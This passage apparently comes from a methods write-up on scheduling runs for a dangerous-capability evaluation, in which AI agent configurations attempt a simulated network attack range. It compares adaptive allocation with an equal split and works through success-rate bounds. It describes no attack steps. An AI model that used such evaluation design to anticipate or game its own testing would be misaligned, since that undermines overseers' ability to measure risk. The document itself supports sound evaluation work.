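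| 80 | 16 steps | No. 3: 4 of 10; No. 6: 3 of 10; No. 1: 1 of 10; No. 8: 1 of 10 | 15 to No. 3, 10 to No. 6, 5 to No. 1 (by coin toss) |
| 110 | 19 steps | No. 6: 5 of 20; No. 3: 3 of 25; No. 8: 1 of 10 | 15 to No. 6, 10 to No. 3, 5 to No. 8 |
| 140 | 22 steps | No. 6: 6 of 35; No. 8: 2 of 15; No. 3: 1 of 35 | 15 to No. 6, 10 to No. 8, 5 to No. 3 |

Configuration 3 leads at first because it often gets past step 16, but it rarely gets past step 22. Its early lead is weak evidence, because even if all eight configurations were equally good, one of them would have at least four of the nine high scores about 10% of the time. The plan therefore doesn't give a whole batch to the leader. By the end of the search, configuration 6 has had 50 runs, and the four configurations that never reached the top three have had ten each.

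The tester can do all the runs in each stage in parallel. The plan has five stages, counting the three batches separately, so it can finish in five days if no run takes longer than a day.

The reserve is needed because a single good run is weak evidence of how often the result will recur. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tests AI systems on simulated networks, reports high variance between runs. If three of the 30 repeat runs complete the range, the 95% confidence interval for the configuration's success rate is about 2% to 27%. A rare success may not recur in 30 runs, so the tester should also try the original attack on a fresh copy of the network.

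How much the plan gains depends on whether the partial scores identify the configuration that can finish. Suppose only one of the eight configurations can. The table gives the chance that it finishes at least once in the 170 search runs, for three success rates.

| Rank of that configuration in all three batches | Its runs | Success rate 0.3% | Success rate 3% | Success rate 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
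| First | 55 | 15% | 81% | Over 99% |
| Second | 40 | 11% | 70% | Over 99% |
| Third | 25 | 7% | 53% | 98% |
| Lower than third | 10 | 3% | 26% | 80% |
| Equal split, for comparison | 21 | 6% | 47% | 97% |

The plan matters most when the success rate is around 3%. At 15%, an equal split will almost certainly find a success anyway, and at 0.3% both approaches will probably fail. Even at 3%, the plan is worthwhile only if the ranking is informative. If the right configuration always ranks either first or below third, it has to rank first at least 38% of the time for the plan to beat an equal split. If the ranking is random and stays the same throughout, the plan succeeds 42% of the time, compared with 47% for the equal split.

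An equal split is better when a configuration's partial progress is a poor predictor of whether it will finish, for instance because every configuration gets stuck at the same step for different reasons. It is also better when runs only pass or fail, because the tester then has no way to rank configurations before the first success.

An equal split is also better when the main aim is to support a claim that no configuration is dangerous. If none of the 200 runs completes the range, an equal split leaves 25 failures for each configuration and a 95% upper bound of 11% on each success rate. Under the plan, a configuration with only ten failures has a bound of 26%. With no winner to rerun, the tester could spend the reserve on the four configurations with the fewest runs and lower their bounds to about 16%.

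The tester doesn't have to choose between adaptive allocation and an equal split at the start, because the plan's first 80 runs are split equally. If the high scores are spread evenly over the eight configurations after those runs, the tester can keep running all eight equally often.
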